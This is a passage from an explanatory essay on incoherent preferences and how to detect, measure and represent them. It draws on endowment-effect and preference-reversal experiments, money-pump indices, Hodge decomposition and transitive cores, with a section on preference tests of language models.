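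A more detailed description has implications that we can test. If the agent really values an apple at $2 before lunch and $1 after, it should prefer getting an apple before lunch to getting one after. If it says it doesn't care when it gets the apple, the cycle comes back:

$1 ~ apple after lunch ~ apple before lunch ~ $2 ≻ $1.

We should therefore ask whether the agent cares about the difference we used to separate the options. Adding the time of day to the description doesn't explain the pattern if the agent is indifferent to the time of day.

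### Whether any behaviour maximizes some utility function

If we can include anything in the description of an option, we can include the entire history of the world. Any behaviour then maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does in each history and 0 to everything else. Grace discusses this objection, which she attributes to Rohin Shah, in a debate about whether advanced AI systems will pursue goals. In her example, a creature that twitches on the ground maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches. Similarly, we could say that the two-price agent just wanted to make its particular series of trades.

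Grace replies that coherence depends on the agent's actual preferences and beliefs as well as its behaviour. She imagines an assistant that buys someone a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the membership to evenings. The assistant now pays $6 for less than it first got for $5. It could have wanted exactly that sequence of purchases. But if it made them because it likes memberships, better memberships and money, and weighed these inconsistently, it is incoherent even though some utility function fits what it did.

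To show that such inner differences are real, Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. The other is stuck because one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car moves, but we would expect the second couple to drive off once they settle their disagreement. Grace admits that it isn't always clear what counts as a preference inside a creature, so this reply works best when we can ask the agent or examine how it makes decisions.

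Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* gives a reply that uses only behaviour, treating coherence as a claim about utility over specified things. If we specify that only apples and dollars matter, we can't explain a choice by saying that the agent liked making it.

In the theorem, an agent moves between states for a fixed number of steps, the result of each action is certain, and only the final state has value. Suppose that at the same step, the agent moves to X from one state and to Y from another, although it could have moved to either from both states. If it is maximizing the value of the final state, the final states it goes on to reach from X and Y must be equally valuable, because otherwise one of the two choices was a mistake.

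If chains of these equalities connect all the final states, the agent's behaviour is optimal only if every final state has the same value. For example, this is true of an agent that could move to any state at any step but always stays where it is. Staying put everywhere is optimal only if each state is at least as good as all the others.

The theorem depends on having no rewards before the final state. If we could add rewards at earlier steps, we could make any behaviour optimal by rewarding whatever the agent did. So we can always find some utility function for the two-price agent, but we may have to give up the idea that it cares about apples and dollars.

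We still have to choose which things to specify. A commenter on the post objects that any system is an optimizer relative to some way of describing the world. Wentworth answers that the theorem only requires a distinction between what is near the agent and what is far away in space or time, because it is about agents whose choices aim at distant results. When testing preferences, it is safest to decide how to describe the options before seeing the choices, and to include only differences the agent cares about.

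The theorem is based only on choices, so it can't be used to distinguish a gap from indifference. John and David keep mushroom when they could have anchovy, and keep anchovy when they could have mushroom, so the two would count as equally valuable under the theorem. We still need the other tests to find out whether they have a gap.

The agent prefers A to B but seems indifferent between A and C and between B and C. The table lists a question to ask about each explanation of this pattern.

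| Explanation | Question | Answer that supports it | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferential gap | Would the agent swap A and C, or C and B, in either direction for a tiny bonus? | No | A set of utility functions that must all agree |
| Limited discrimination | Is there an option the agent ranks strictly between A and B? | No | One utility function with a threshold |
| Coarse description | Does the agent care which version of C it gets? | Yes | One utility function over more detailed options |
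| Incoherent preferences | All three of the above | Yes, yes, no | No utility function over the options as described |

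## Experiments on people and language models

The clearest evidence of crossing curves would be one person who gives two prices for the same thing while holding the same goods. Most experiments test for this indirectly, by giving similar groups of people different starting points and comparing the trades each group accepts.

### Mugs and chocolate

In *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, Knetsch (1989) ran an experiment with three classes of students at the University of Victoria. One class received a coffee mug each, filled in a short questionnaire, and could then swap the mug for a large bar of Swiss chocolate. A second class started with the chocolate and could swap it for a mug. A third class just chose between the two.

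| Starting point | Students | Left with a mug | Left with chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 76 | 89% | 11% |
| Chocolate | 87 | 10% | 90% |
| Neither | 55 | 56% | 44% |

If the starting point made no difference, about the same share of each class would have left with a mug. No student started from both positions, but if the classes were alike, 89% would keep a mug and 90% would keep chocolate, so at least 79% would keep whichever one they were holding.

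We can see why this suggests crossing curves if we treat both goods as divisible and graph one such student's preferences, with mugs on the horizontal axis and chocolate on the vertical axis.

- When the student starts with one mug, one bar isn't enough to make them trade. The curve through one mug therefore meets the chocolate axis above one bar.
- When the student starts with one bar, one mug isn't enough. The curve through one bar therefore meets the mug axis beyond one mug.

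The curve through one mug meets the chocolate axis farther from the origin than the other curve does, but meets the mug axis closer to the origin, so the two curves cross somewhere in between. Knetsch calls such curves nonreversible, because the trades a person accepts in one direction don't match those they accept in the other.

This assumes that the students strictly preferred what they had. An indifferent student might also have kept it, and then a single curve would run through both points. In *The Endowment Effect*, a review of the research, Ericson and Fuster (2013) point out that swaps reveal little about the size of the effect, since a tiny change in preferences can change the choices of many nearly indifferent people.

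Knetsch's second experiment used prices, which are more informative. 41 students received two small chocolate bars and named the least money they would take for both. Another 39 received $2 and named the fewest bars they would take for it. A random draw set the actual terms, so nobody could gain by giving a false answer. On average, a bar was worth $1.83 to students who started with chocolate and $0.90 to students who started with money. Simple indifference can't explain a difference this large, but a preferential gap could if students had no preference between a bar and sums in that range.

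### Sellers and choosers

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, set up markets to test whether people misunderstood the trading rules. In the first market, 44 Cornell students began by trading tokens that the experimenters would redeem for cash, at a different value for each student. Theory predicted 33 trades over three rounds, and the students made 33.

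Half the students then received mugs that sold for $6 in the campus bookstore. If ownership didn't affect value, about half the mugs should have changed hands, since about half would have started with the people who valued them less. The students made only 20% of the predicted trades. The median selling price was more than twice the median buying price, and four rounds of trading with full feedback didn't bring the two prices closer.

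Buyers and sellers don't face the same decision, because a seller starts out richer by the value of a mug. Two further experiments therefore added a group of choosers, who had no mug and picked between a mug and a sum of money at each of several prices. Sellers also ended up with either the mug or the money, so they faced the same final outcomes as choosers.

| Median value of a mug | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers |
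|---|---|---|---|
| 77 Simon Fraser students | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| 117 University of British Columbia students | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

This is about as close as the mug experiments come to finding two prices at one bundle. Given a choice between leaving with a mug or with $5, the typical seller would take the mug and the typical chooser would take the $5. But sellers and choosers are different people, so we have to assume that the groups were alike before the experimenters handed out the mugs.

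### A set of curves for each starting point

Tversky and Kahneman (1991), in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, gave each starting point its own set of indifference curves. Curves from the same set never cross, but curves from different sets can. In a simple version of their model, an agent that starts with bundle r judges each good in bundle x separately and adds up the results:

- a gain counts as u(x) − u(r),
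- a loss counts as λ × (u(x) − u(r)), where λ is greater than 1.

The number λ measures loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Suppose a mug is worth $3 to someone before any extra weight on losses, and λ is 2 for both mugs and money. As a chooser, they take the mug over any sum below $3. As a seller, they count the loss of the mug double and ask for at least $6. As a buyer, they count the loss of money double and pay at most $1.50.

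We can estimate λ from the medians in the table. Dividing the sellers' value by the choosers' value gives about 2.3 for mugs in the first experiment and 2 in the second. Dividing the choosers' value by the buyers' value gives about 1.1 for money in the first experiment and 1.75 in the second. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler conclude that people are reluctant to sell but hardly reluctant to buy. This conclusion fits the first experiment better than the second.

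If we include the starting point in the description of each option, the model contains no cycle. Even if we don't, this agent asks a higher price as a seller than it pays as a buyer, so it mostly keeps what it has, unlike the agent with two prices for an apple.

If the agent's starting point moves with its holdings, no series of trades it accepts can return it to the holdings it began with. Suppose a trade brings gains worth g and losses worth l, before losses are given their extra weight λ. The agent accepts only if g is at least λ × l, and since λ is greater than 1, g must be greater than l. Every trade it accepts therefore increases the unweighted value of its holdings. Its indifference curves cross, but this doesn't make all the options on them equivalent.

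### Changing the procedure

The endowment effect is the tendency to value something more once one owns it. Some researchers doubt that the experiments reveal such preferences. In *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions*, Plott and Zeiler suspected that people misunderstood the task. For instance, people might have named low prices as buyers and high prices as sellers out of habit, although the rules gave them no reason to. According to Ericson and Fuster, the difference between buying and selling prices for mugs disappeared when Plott and Zeiler gave people paid practice and kept their answers anonymous. Across 74 participants, buyers named slightly higher prices than sellers, but the difference was not significant.

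In 2007 Plott and Zeiler studied swaps like Knetsch's. A student who receives a mug might take it for a gift and think it rude to hand it back, or might assume that the experimenter picked the better item for them. When Plott and Zeiler made clear that chance had decided who got what, stopped stressing ownership and let people choose in private, most or all of the reluctance to swap went away.

If these misunderstandings fully explained the results, the indifference curves would not cross. A student who thinks the mug must be the better item has different beliefs from one who received chocolate, and two people with the same preferences can choose differently if their beliefs differ. A student who keeps the mug out of politeness is choosing between a mug and a chocolate bar plus some embarrassment.

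Later experiments didn't settle the matter. Ericson and Fuster describe a study by Isoni and colleagues that randomly assigned people to the old or the new procedures and found no significant price difference for mugs under either. It did find a clear difference for lottery tickets, which practice didn't reduce. Koh and Wong restored the difference for mugs by keeping the mug away from buyers and describing a sale more as a loss. Knetsch and Wong found that people who were physically holding an item were very reluctant to swap it, even though they knew they didn't own it yet. So holding an item may matter more, and ownership alone less, than the early experiments suggested.

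### Experience and expectations

People who trade a lot show less of the effect. The economist John List ran swaps at sports-card shows and found that inexperienced collectors were reluctant to trade, while the most experienced traders weren't. This held for mugs, chocolate and sports memorabilia. The experienced traders might have been people who never felt the reluctance, so in 2011 List paid a random half of 60 participants to trade more over six months. Ericson and Fuster report that the share willing to swap rose from 10% to over 50% in this group and stayed below 25% in the other.

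Engelmann and Hollard (2009), in *A Shock Therapy Against the "Endowment Effect"*, achieved something similar in one session. Their 74 participants in Martinique went through three rounds of trading with everyday goods such as coffee, rice and cola. Some could choose whether to trade, while the others lost their item unless they exchanged it. Everyone then received a new item, either a rewritable DVD or a pack of paper, and could swap it for the other in private.

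Without an endowment effect, the average trading rate in this last step should be 50%. It was 31.9% after free trading and 46.3% after forced trading. Engelmann and Hollard conclude that much of the reluctance to trade comes from uncertainty about trading itself, such as the risk of a bad deal or an awkward exchange. People learn little about this in free markets because they avoid the trades they would learn from. The samples are small, however, and people who had just been forced to trade three times may have thought the experimenters wanted them to trade again.

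Perhaps people compare outcomes with what they expect to have, rather than with what they have now. In an earlier experiment, Ericson and Fuster gave everyone a mug and either a 10% or a 90% chance of being allowed to swap it for a pen. Only 23% of people with the 10% chance wanted to swap, compared with 57% of those with the 90% chance. Heffetz and List ran a similar experiment and found almost no effect of expectations, with results precise enough to rule out even a moderate one.

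The question matters here because a loss-averse agent could be led in circles if its expectations set the starting point for gains and losses. Suppose a mug and a pen are each worth $3 to someone who counts losses double. They are holding the mug but expect to leave with the pen. Keeping the mug would feel like a gain of $3 and a loss of $6, so they would pay up to $1.50 to swap it for the pen. If they then came to expect a mug, they would pay again to swap back. The proof that a loss-averse agent can't go round in a circle fails here because the starting point no longer moves with the agent's holdings. However, someone would have to keep changing what this person expects.

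*The Endowment Effect in the General Population* (Fehr and Kübler, 2022) reports more recent evidence from outside the laboratory. Interviewers for a large German household survey gave people a towel or a notebook at random and later offered to swap it for the other. Only 32% swapped. Changing people's expectations of being able to swap made no clear difference, and people who were more loss averse on a separate measure weren't more reluctant to trade. So the reluctance seems real and fairly common, but loss aversion, which would give each starting point its own indifference curves, is only one of several explanations.

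### Gambles with two prices

Preference reversals are better evidence of a cycle, because the same person gives all the answers. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, used pairs of gambles such as these:

- The safe gamble wins $4 with probability 35/36 and loses $1 otherwise.
- The long shot wins $16 with probability 11/36 and loses $1.50 otherwise.

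Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the safe gamble but put a higher price on the long shot. Suppose someone does this with prices of $4 for the safe gamble and $6 for the long shot. Their answers form a cycle:

safe gamble ≻ long shot ~ $6 ≻ $4 ~ safe gamble.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had discovered the pattern in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. In their first experiment, 127 of 173 people gave the long shot a higher price in every pair where they had chosen the safe gamble. The economists Grether and Plott hoped to show that the effect came from flaws in the psychologists' methods, such as a lack of real payments. But in their own experiment, when people had chosen the safe gamble, they priced the long shot higher 56% of the time without real incentives and 70% with them. The opposite reversal happened only 11% and 13%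 of the time. Careless answers alone would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided result.

It still isn't obvious which answers are at fault. In *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) also asked people to choose between each gamble and a fixed sum between the two prices, such as $5 in our example. If the person takes the long shot over $5 and $5 over the safe gamble, their choices alone form a cycle. If they take $5 over both gambles, the $6 price for the long shot was too high. Only about 10% of the reversals were cycles of choices, and nearly two-thirds came from overpricing the long shot.

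Some people take this to mean that preferences are mostly transitive, but someone who says the long shot is worth $6 and then takes $5 instead has two values for the same gamble. This is much like the agent with two values for an apple, except that the two values come from two ways of asking. If we treat only choices as showing preferences, the overpricing is a mistake in reporting them, though it can still cost the person money if a stated price commits them to a trade.

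Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, made people pay for it. With our prices, the experimenter would:

1. sell the person the long shot for $6,
2. swap it for the safe gamble, which the person prefers,
3. buy the safe gamble back for $4.

The person is then $2 poorer and holds the same gambles as before. Chu and Chu report that three transactions were enough to eliminate the reversals.

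That is much faster than the endowment effect faded for List's traders, and four or five rounds in the mug markets made no difference. One likely reason is that a person who goes through this loop sees their money disappear, whereas someone who refuses to swap a mug only misses a trade they might have liked. However, people can escape the loop by lowering the price they state for the long shot, so the fading shows that they stopped giving answers that cost them money, but not whether their preferences were coherent all along.

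### Choices by language models

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions, far more than a person would answer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs drawn from 500 written descriptions of outcomes and asked which outcome they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as answers. They asked about pairs several times in both orders to estimate the probability that a model would choose each outcome in a pair.

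To allow for noise in the answers, they then fitted a random utility model. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model picks x over y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ turns a larger difference into a probability closer to 1. The fit improved as models got larger. Cycles also became rarer, and for the largest models they turned up in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes. Flipping a coin for each answer would give 25%, so the answers of these models have a good deal of order in them.

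A rate below 1% can still mean many cycles. There are about 20.7 million ways to choose three outcomes from 500, so a rate of 1% would mean about 207,000 cycles. Random sets also tend to contain outcomes that are far apart in value, such as a small gift and a disaster, and even an agent with incoherent preferences will usually rank those consistently.

A utility function can fit the two-price agent's choices almost perfectly even though the agent's preferences are incoherent. Suppose the agent compares every pair from 102 options: an apple, and every whole number of dollars from $0 to $100. A utility function that values the apple halfway between $1 and $2 matches the agent on all but two of the 5,151 pairs. The exceptions are the apple against $1 and the apple against $2, where the agent is indifferent but the function ranks one option higher. Only one of the 171,700 possible sets of three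 options contains a cycle. The agent would pass almost any statistical test, yet if it has both prices whatever it holds, it can trade its way from nearly any bundle of apples and dollars to any other.

So a good fit shows that one ranking predicts most of the answers on the list. This is informative, because a model that answered at random, or repeated whichever letter it favoured, wouldn't give such a ranking. But a good fit doesn't show that the remaining errors are harmless noise, or that the model would act on the ranking in other tasks. Mazeika and colleagues looked at the last point by asking the largest models open-ended questions. The answers matched the outcome with the highest fitted utility a little more than 60% of the time.

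### Exchange rates inferred from a fit

Mazeika and colleagues also estimated how models trade off different goods. They asked about various quantities of each good and fitted a curve for its utility,

u(N) = a × ln(N) + b,

where N is the quantity and a and b are different for each good. The exchange rate comes from finding quantities of two goods with the same utility. By this method, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one life in Japan about as much as ten lives in the United States.

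This result can't show whether the model has conflicting exchange rates. A utility function gives only one exchange rate at each point. If a model had two, the fitted rate would fall somewhere between them, and the conflict would look like noise.

To find a conflict, we would need to measure each exchange rate separately and check whether the rates are consistent around a loop of trades. Suppose a model's answers imply that a loaf of bread is worth two apples, an apple is worth $1, and a loaf is worth $3. An agent with these rates could sell a loaf for $3, buy three apples, and exchange two of them for a loaf, leaving it with an extra apple. A single utility function fitted to the same answers might value an apple at $1.20 and a loaf at $2.70, which would hide the conflict.

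### The order of the options

A model's choice may also depend on which option comes first. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT compare its own answers with those of a weaker system, Vicuna-13B. By changing only the order of the answers, they could make Vicuna-13B win on 66 of 80 questions. ChatGPT was judging quality rather than expressing preferences over outcomes, but the format of the comparison was the same.

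The order of the options is somewhat like ownership in the mug experiment, since it changes the choice without changing the options themselves. Mazeika and colleagues account for this by averaging over both orders. A model that always picks the first option then has a 50% probability of choosing each, which counts as indifference in the fit.

That could be right, but the model might instead have a preferential gap or not be comparing the options at all. A small bonus would help here too. If the model keeps picking the first option even when we slightly improve the second, we shouldn't record a tie.

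*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu et al., 2025) looked directly for cycles in a judge model's preferences. A common way to rank language models is to have a judge model compare each one's answers with those of a single baseline model. Xu and colleagues found that the judge's preferences weren't always transitive, so the ranking could change with the choice of baseline. Comparing every model with every other and then fitting one score to each gave rankings closer to those based on human votes. The fitted scores are useful for ranking models, but the judge's preferences still contain cycles, which the scores can't represent.

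## Measuring incoherence and representing it without a utility function

The definition of incoherent preferences only tells us whether an agent is incoherent, not how much. An agent that values an apple at both $1 and $1.01 is incoherent, and so is one that values it at both $1 and $100. To say which is more incoherent, we need to measure the size of the contradiction. Economists have mostly done this with records of what people buy.

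### Contradictions in spending

Suppose a shopper spends $10 on apples and pears on each of two days.

| Day | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Bundle bought | Cost | Cost of the other day's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | $10 | $8 |
| Tuesday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | $10 | $8 |

On Monday, the shopper could have bought Tuesday's bundle and $2 worth of extra fruit. If they always buy the best bundle they can afford, and more fruit is better, Monday's bundle must be strictly better than Tuesday's. The same reasoning applied to Tuesday's purchase implies that Tuesday's bundle is strictly better than Monday's, so no utility function that rises with the amount of fruit fits both purchases.

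These purchases are exactly twice the size of those in Hosoya's example, where someone with coherent preferences spends their money badly. So contradictory purchases don't prove that the shopper's preferences are contradictory, because the shopper may just be bad at finding what they like.

The economist Sydney Afriat proposed measuring the contradiction by how much waste we must allow to remove it. For a number e between 0 and 1, we count a purchase as evidence of a preference over another bundle only if the other bundle cost at most e times what the shopper spent. Afriat's efficiency index is the upper limit of the values of e that leave no contradiction. With e = 0.9, the other bundle's $8 is below the $9 limit on both days, so the contradiction remains. With e = 0.8, the other bundle costs exactly the $8 limit, so the shopper could be indifferent between the bundles, which removes the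 contradiction. The index is therefore 0.8, which means we have to let the shopper waste 20% of each budget.

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, instead measure the money a trader could make from the shopper. The shopper paid $20 for the two bundles. A trader who bought Tuesday's bundle at Monday's prices, and Monday's bundle at Tuesday's prices, would pay $16 for the same fruit. The trader could then make $4 by selling each bundle to the shopper on the day the shopper wants it. The money pump index is this gain divided by what the shopper spent, so here it is 4/20, or 20%. For a longer cycle of purchases, we add up the differences between the cost of each bundle and the cost of the next one at the same prices, then divide by total spending.

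The two indices agree about this shopper, but they can disagree about others who face the same prices.

| Bought on Monday | Bought on Tuesday | Cost of the other bundle, Monday | Cost of the other bundle, Tuesday | Afriat's index | Money pump index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 apples, 2 pears | 2 apples, 4 pears | $8 of $10 | $8 of $10 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 5 apples | 2 apples, 4 pears | $8 of $10 | $5 of $10 | 0.8 | 35% |
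| 4 apples, 1 pear | 3 apples, 3 pears | $9 of $9 | $6 of $9 | 1 | 17% |

Afriat's index depends only on the comparison in a cycle that the smallest allowance removes. The shopper who buys five apples on Monday could have saved $5 on Tuesday instead of $2, but the index is the same, because an allowance of 20% already removes Monday's comparison. The shopper who buys 3 apples and 3 pears on Tuesday gets a perfect score despite the contradiction, because the two bundles cost the same on Monday and any allowance, however small, removes that comparison. Echenique and colleagues give an example in which Afriat's index is 1 while the money pump index is as close to 100% as we like.

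The money pump index can be misleading when there are several cycles. Echenique and colleagues take the mean or median over all of them, but *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) shows that this average can rise when a shopper becomes more consistent. Doubling the quantities in its example gives our original shopper a third purchase, 3⅓ apples and 3⅓ pears at Monday's prices. There are now four cycles, worth $4, $4, $2 and $2 to a trader, an average of $3. If the shopper had bought very slightly fewer apples and very slightly more pears the third time, both $2 cycles would have disappeared and the average would have risen to $4.

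Using only the largest cycle doesn't solve the problem, because a trader could make more from two smaller ones. In another example from Lanier and colleagues, the largest cycle is worth $5, but two separate cycles are worth $4 each. They therefore propose measuring incoherence by the most a trader could make in total without losing money in any round. They prove that this equals the shopper's overspending under the utility function that makes it smallest. It is also easy to compute, whereas the average across cycles isn't, because 26 purchases allow about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles.

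The condition that the trader can't lose money in any round is important. Suppose someone buys one apple and one pear at $1 each, and later, during a holiday, two of each at $2 each. They spend $10 in total, but would have spent $8 buying the two bundles in the opposite order. Their choices don't contradict each other, since they couldn't have bought the larger bundle with the $2 they spent the first time. A trader could still make $2 overall, but only by losing $2 in the first round and gaining $4 in the second.

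Echenique and colleagues applied their index to 494 American households' food purchases over two years, grouped into four-week periods. They found contradictions in 396 households, but the average index was only about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 a month. Every contradiction was small enough to have come from errors in the recorded prices, which left out coupons. However, their test of this explanation rarely rejects it, even when it is false.

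They also simulated shoppers who divided the same budgets among foods at random, and only three or four in 494 contradicted themselves. So someone with no preferences would nearly always pass on these budgets. This is partly because two purchases can conflict only if each bundle was affordable when the shopper bought the other. If one budget covers everything the other does and more, choices from the two can't conflict.

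Neither index measures how far an incoherence spreads. An agent that values an apple at both $1 and $1.01 loses only a cent each time it buys at the higher price and sells at the lower, but its web can be as large as that of an agent that values the apple at both $1 and $2.

Some measures don't need prices. *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* lists one by Houtman and Maks, which finds the largest consistent subset of the data. We can also apply this idea to a list of stated preferences. For the person who accidentally put the worst of ten toppings above the best, it keeps 44 of the 45 answers.

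### Scores and a circular remainder

Counting answers ignores how strong each preference is. Suppose the person whose preferences for pizza toppings form a circle would pay $3 to swap pineapple for onion, $1 to swap onion for mushroom, and $2 to swap mushroom for pineapple. Making all three swaps would cost them $6 and leave them with the topping they started with.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, split strengths like these into differences between scores, with one score for each option, and a circular remainder. The best scores minimize the sum of the squared remainders.

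With three options, we can find the scores and the remainder by hand. Differences between scores cancel out around a circle, so the whole $6 has to go into the remainder. Splitting it equally gives the smallest sum of squares, 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, while putting all $6 on one comparison gives 36. The remainder is therefore $2 on each step, and we subtract it from each strength to get the differences between scores.

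| Comparison | Strength | Difference between scores | Circular remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onion over pineapple | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Pineapple over mushroom | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mushroom over onion | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Sum of squares | 14 | 2 | 12 |

The squared strengths of the two parts add up to the squared strengths of the original preferences, which total 14. The circular part accounts for 12 of that total, or 86%. The scores could be 1 for onion and 0 for both pineapple and mushroom.

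The method also works for exchange rates if we take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. In the earlier example of a language model's answers, a loaf of bread is worth $3 but also two apples at $1 each, so the loop is off by a factor of 1.5. The best fit spreads this factor equally over the three rates, changing each by the cube root of 1.5, or about 1.14. The fitted prices are $1.14 for an apple and $2.62 for a loaf. These prices don't show that the original answers were inconsistent, so we have to report the remainder along with them.

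Jiang and colleagues call the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the scores. If it's small, the scores account for most of the strengths, and we can use them to rank the options. If it's large, no ranking describes the preferences well. But the size of the remainder depends on which comparisons we include. For the agent with two prices for an apple, with strength measured in dollars, a third of the squared strength is circular if we compare only the apple, $1 and $2. If we include every whole number of dollars up to $100, the circular share can fall below one part in a million, because nearly all the comparisons are between sums of money.

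When the remainder is large, we can't use the scores to predict individual choices. For example, onion scores higher than mushroom, but the person would pay to swap onion for mushroom. Pineapple and mushroom have equal scores, but the person would pay $2 to swap mushroom for pineapple.

The scores do show how well each option does on average. When we know the strength of every comparison, an option's score is its average margin over all the options, counting 0 against itself. This is a version of the Borda count, a voting method that ranks candidates by their average position. The ranking of two options can therefore depend on the other options in the list. Suppose we add anchovy, and the person would pay $8 to swap it for pineapple but nothing to swap it for onion. Pineapple now scores higher than onion, 1.75 to 0.5, although the person would still pay $3 to swap pineapple for onion.

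Jiang and colleagues also split the remainder into circles of three options and longer circles that don't break down into threes. They suggest that if most of the remainder comes from circles of three, we can trust the ranking's order for options that are far apart but not for close neighbours. In their example, people might disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but agree that the expensive foods are better.

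This is only a rule of thumb, and it can fail when every pair has been compared. The whole remainder then comes from circles of three, so we would always conclude that distant options are ranked reliably, even for the person with ten toppings, who compared every pair and made their one mistake in comparing the best topping with the worst.

### Functions that compare two options

A utility function assigns a number to each option. If we assign a number to each pair of options instead, we can represent a cycle directly. Wayne Shafer showed how to do this in 1974, as Youmbi (2024) explains in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences*. A preference function r represents an agent's preferences if

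x ≽ y exactly when r(x, y) ≥ 0.

We also require r(y, x) = −r(x, y), so swapping the options reverses the sign. An ordinary utility function gives the special case r(x, y) = u(x) − u(y).

The strengths for the three toppings form a preference function, with r(onion, pineapple) = 3, r(pineapple, mushroom) = 2 and r(mushroom, onion) = 1. If these numbers were differences between utilities, r(onion, mushroom) would have to be 3 + 2 = 5. It is −1, which the definition of a preference function allows.

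Shafer's own example covers bundles of three goods, such as bread, jam and tea. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the amounts in bundle x, his function is

r(x, y) = √(x₂/y₁) + ln(x₃) − √(y₂/x₁) − ln(y₃).

More of any good always makes a bundle better in every comparison. But each square root combines the jam in one bundle with the bread in the other, so we can't separate the function into a utility for x minus a utility for y. We can find a cycle with these three bundles:

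| Bundle | Bread | Jam | Tea | Compared with | Value of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 3 | Q | 0.10 |
| Q | 1 | 4 | 1 | R | 0.70 |
| R | ¼ | 1 | 10 | P | 0.20 |

All three values are positive, so the agent prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P.

With a utility function, the best option on a finite menu is the one with the highest utility. Here a menu of P, Q and R has no best option, because for each bundle there is another on the menu that the agent prefers. If the shopper can also buy mixtures of bundles, the function is continuous, and mixtures compare well with the bundles that go into them, then the budget contains a bundle to which the shopper prefers no other affordable bundle. Youmbi notes that without a condition on mixtures, there may be no such bundle.

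The decision theorist Peter Fishburn used the same idea for lotteries in the 1980s. In his skew-symmetric utility theory, we compare lotteries p and q by averaging over every pair of prizes they could give:

φ(p, q) = Σ p(x) q(y) φ(x, y).

The agent prefers p to q when the result is positive. If φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), the formula gives the difference between the expected utilities of the two lotteries, so expected utility theory is a special case.

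With finitely many prizes, there is always a lottery that no other lottery beats, even when every prize loses to another. For the three toppings, this lottery gives onion with probability 1/3, pineapple with probability 1/6 and mushroom with probability 1/2. Against a guaranteed slice of onion, its average is 1/6 × (−3) + 1/2 × 1 = 0. The averages against pineapple and mushroom are also 0, so the person doesn't prefer any slice, or any other lottery over the slices, to this one. But once the slice is drawn, they would pay to swap it for another, whichever slice it is.

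A function of two options also needs far more numbers than a utility function, one for every pair of options rather than one for every option. And any complete preferences over finitely many options have a preference function, since we can just assign each pair 1, 0 or −1. So we learn nothing about the agent from knowing that one exists, unless we add further conditions, such as continuity.

The two-price agent can be represented more simply with a method by Nishimura and Ok, which Bosi and colleagues describe. It uses several groups of utility functions, and one option is at least as good as another if every function in at least one group gives it at least as high a value. This agent needs only two groups of one function each, with an apple worth $1 in one and $2 in the other.

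### Keeping the comparisons that survive

These functions describe an agent's incoherent preferences without saying which of them we can rely on. Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, assumes that someone has coherent preferences but sometimes makes mistakes, and asks what we can infer from their answers. His rule keeps the comparison x ≽ y only if, for every option z,

- if z ≽ x, then z ≽ y, and
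- if y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

In other words, no third option conflicts with the comparison. The comparisons that remain are the transitive core, and they are always transitive.

We can apply the rule to $1, $2 and an apple that the agent values at both amounts.

1. The agent ranks $2 above $1. The apple is at least as good as both amounts, and both are at least as good as the apple, so it doesn't conflict with this ranking. We keep it.
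2. The agent ranks the apple at least as high as $2. But $1 is at least as good as the apple and not at least as good as $2, so we drop this comparison. We keep the reverse one, that $2 is at least as good as the apple.
3. The agent ranks $1 at least as high as the apple. But the apple is at least as good as $2, and $1 isn't, so we drop this comparison too. We keep the reverse one, that the apple is at least as good as $1.

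The core ranks $2 above the apple and the apple above $1, so a utility function can represent it, for example by assigning them the values 3, 2 and 1. The transitive closure would instead rank all three equally.

The difference is even larger for bundles. Suppose the agent ranks one bundle at least as high as another whenever the first is worth at least as much at either of the agent's two prices. The core keeps exactly the comparisons that hold at both prices. It still ranks four apples above two, which the web does not. Two apples and $2 are worth $4 at one price and $6 at the other, so the core leaves a preferential gap between this bundle and $5. In the earlier committee example, this is like replacing a rule that lets either member approve a trade with one that requires both to agree. Nishimura proves a similar result for groups whose members have the same utilities but disagree about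 probabilities.

Suppose someone has compared all five pizza slices. They like tomato most and anchovy least, but their preferences among onion, pineapple and mushroom form a cycle. The core keeps tomato at the top and anchovy at the bottom, and leaves the other three unranked relative to each other. Unlike the closure, which makes those three equal, the core never adds a weak preference that the person didn't express.

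The core can also keep preferences that are part of a cycle. For the person who put the worst of ten toppings above the best, every one of the 45 preferences is in some cycle, but the core keeps the 28 that correctly rank the eight toppings in between. It drops the other 17, which all involve the best or the worst topping. Dropping 17 comparisons because of one wrong answer is cautious, but the closure would make all ten toppings equal.

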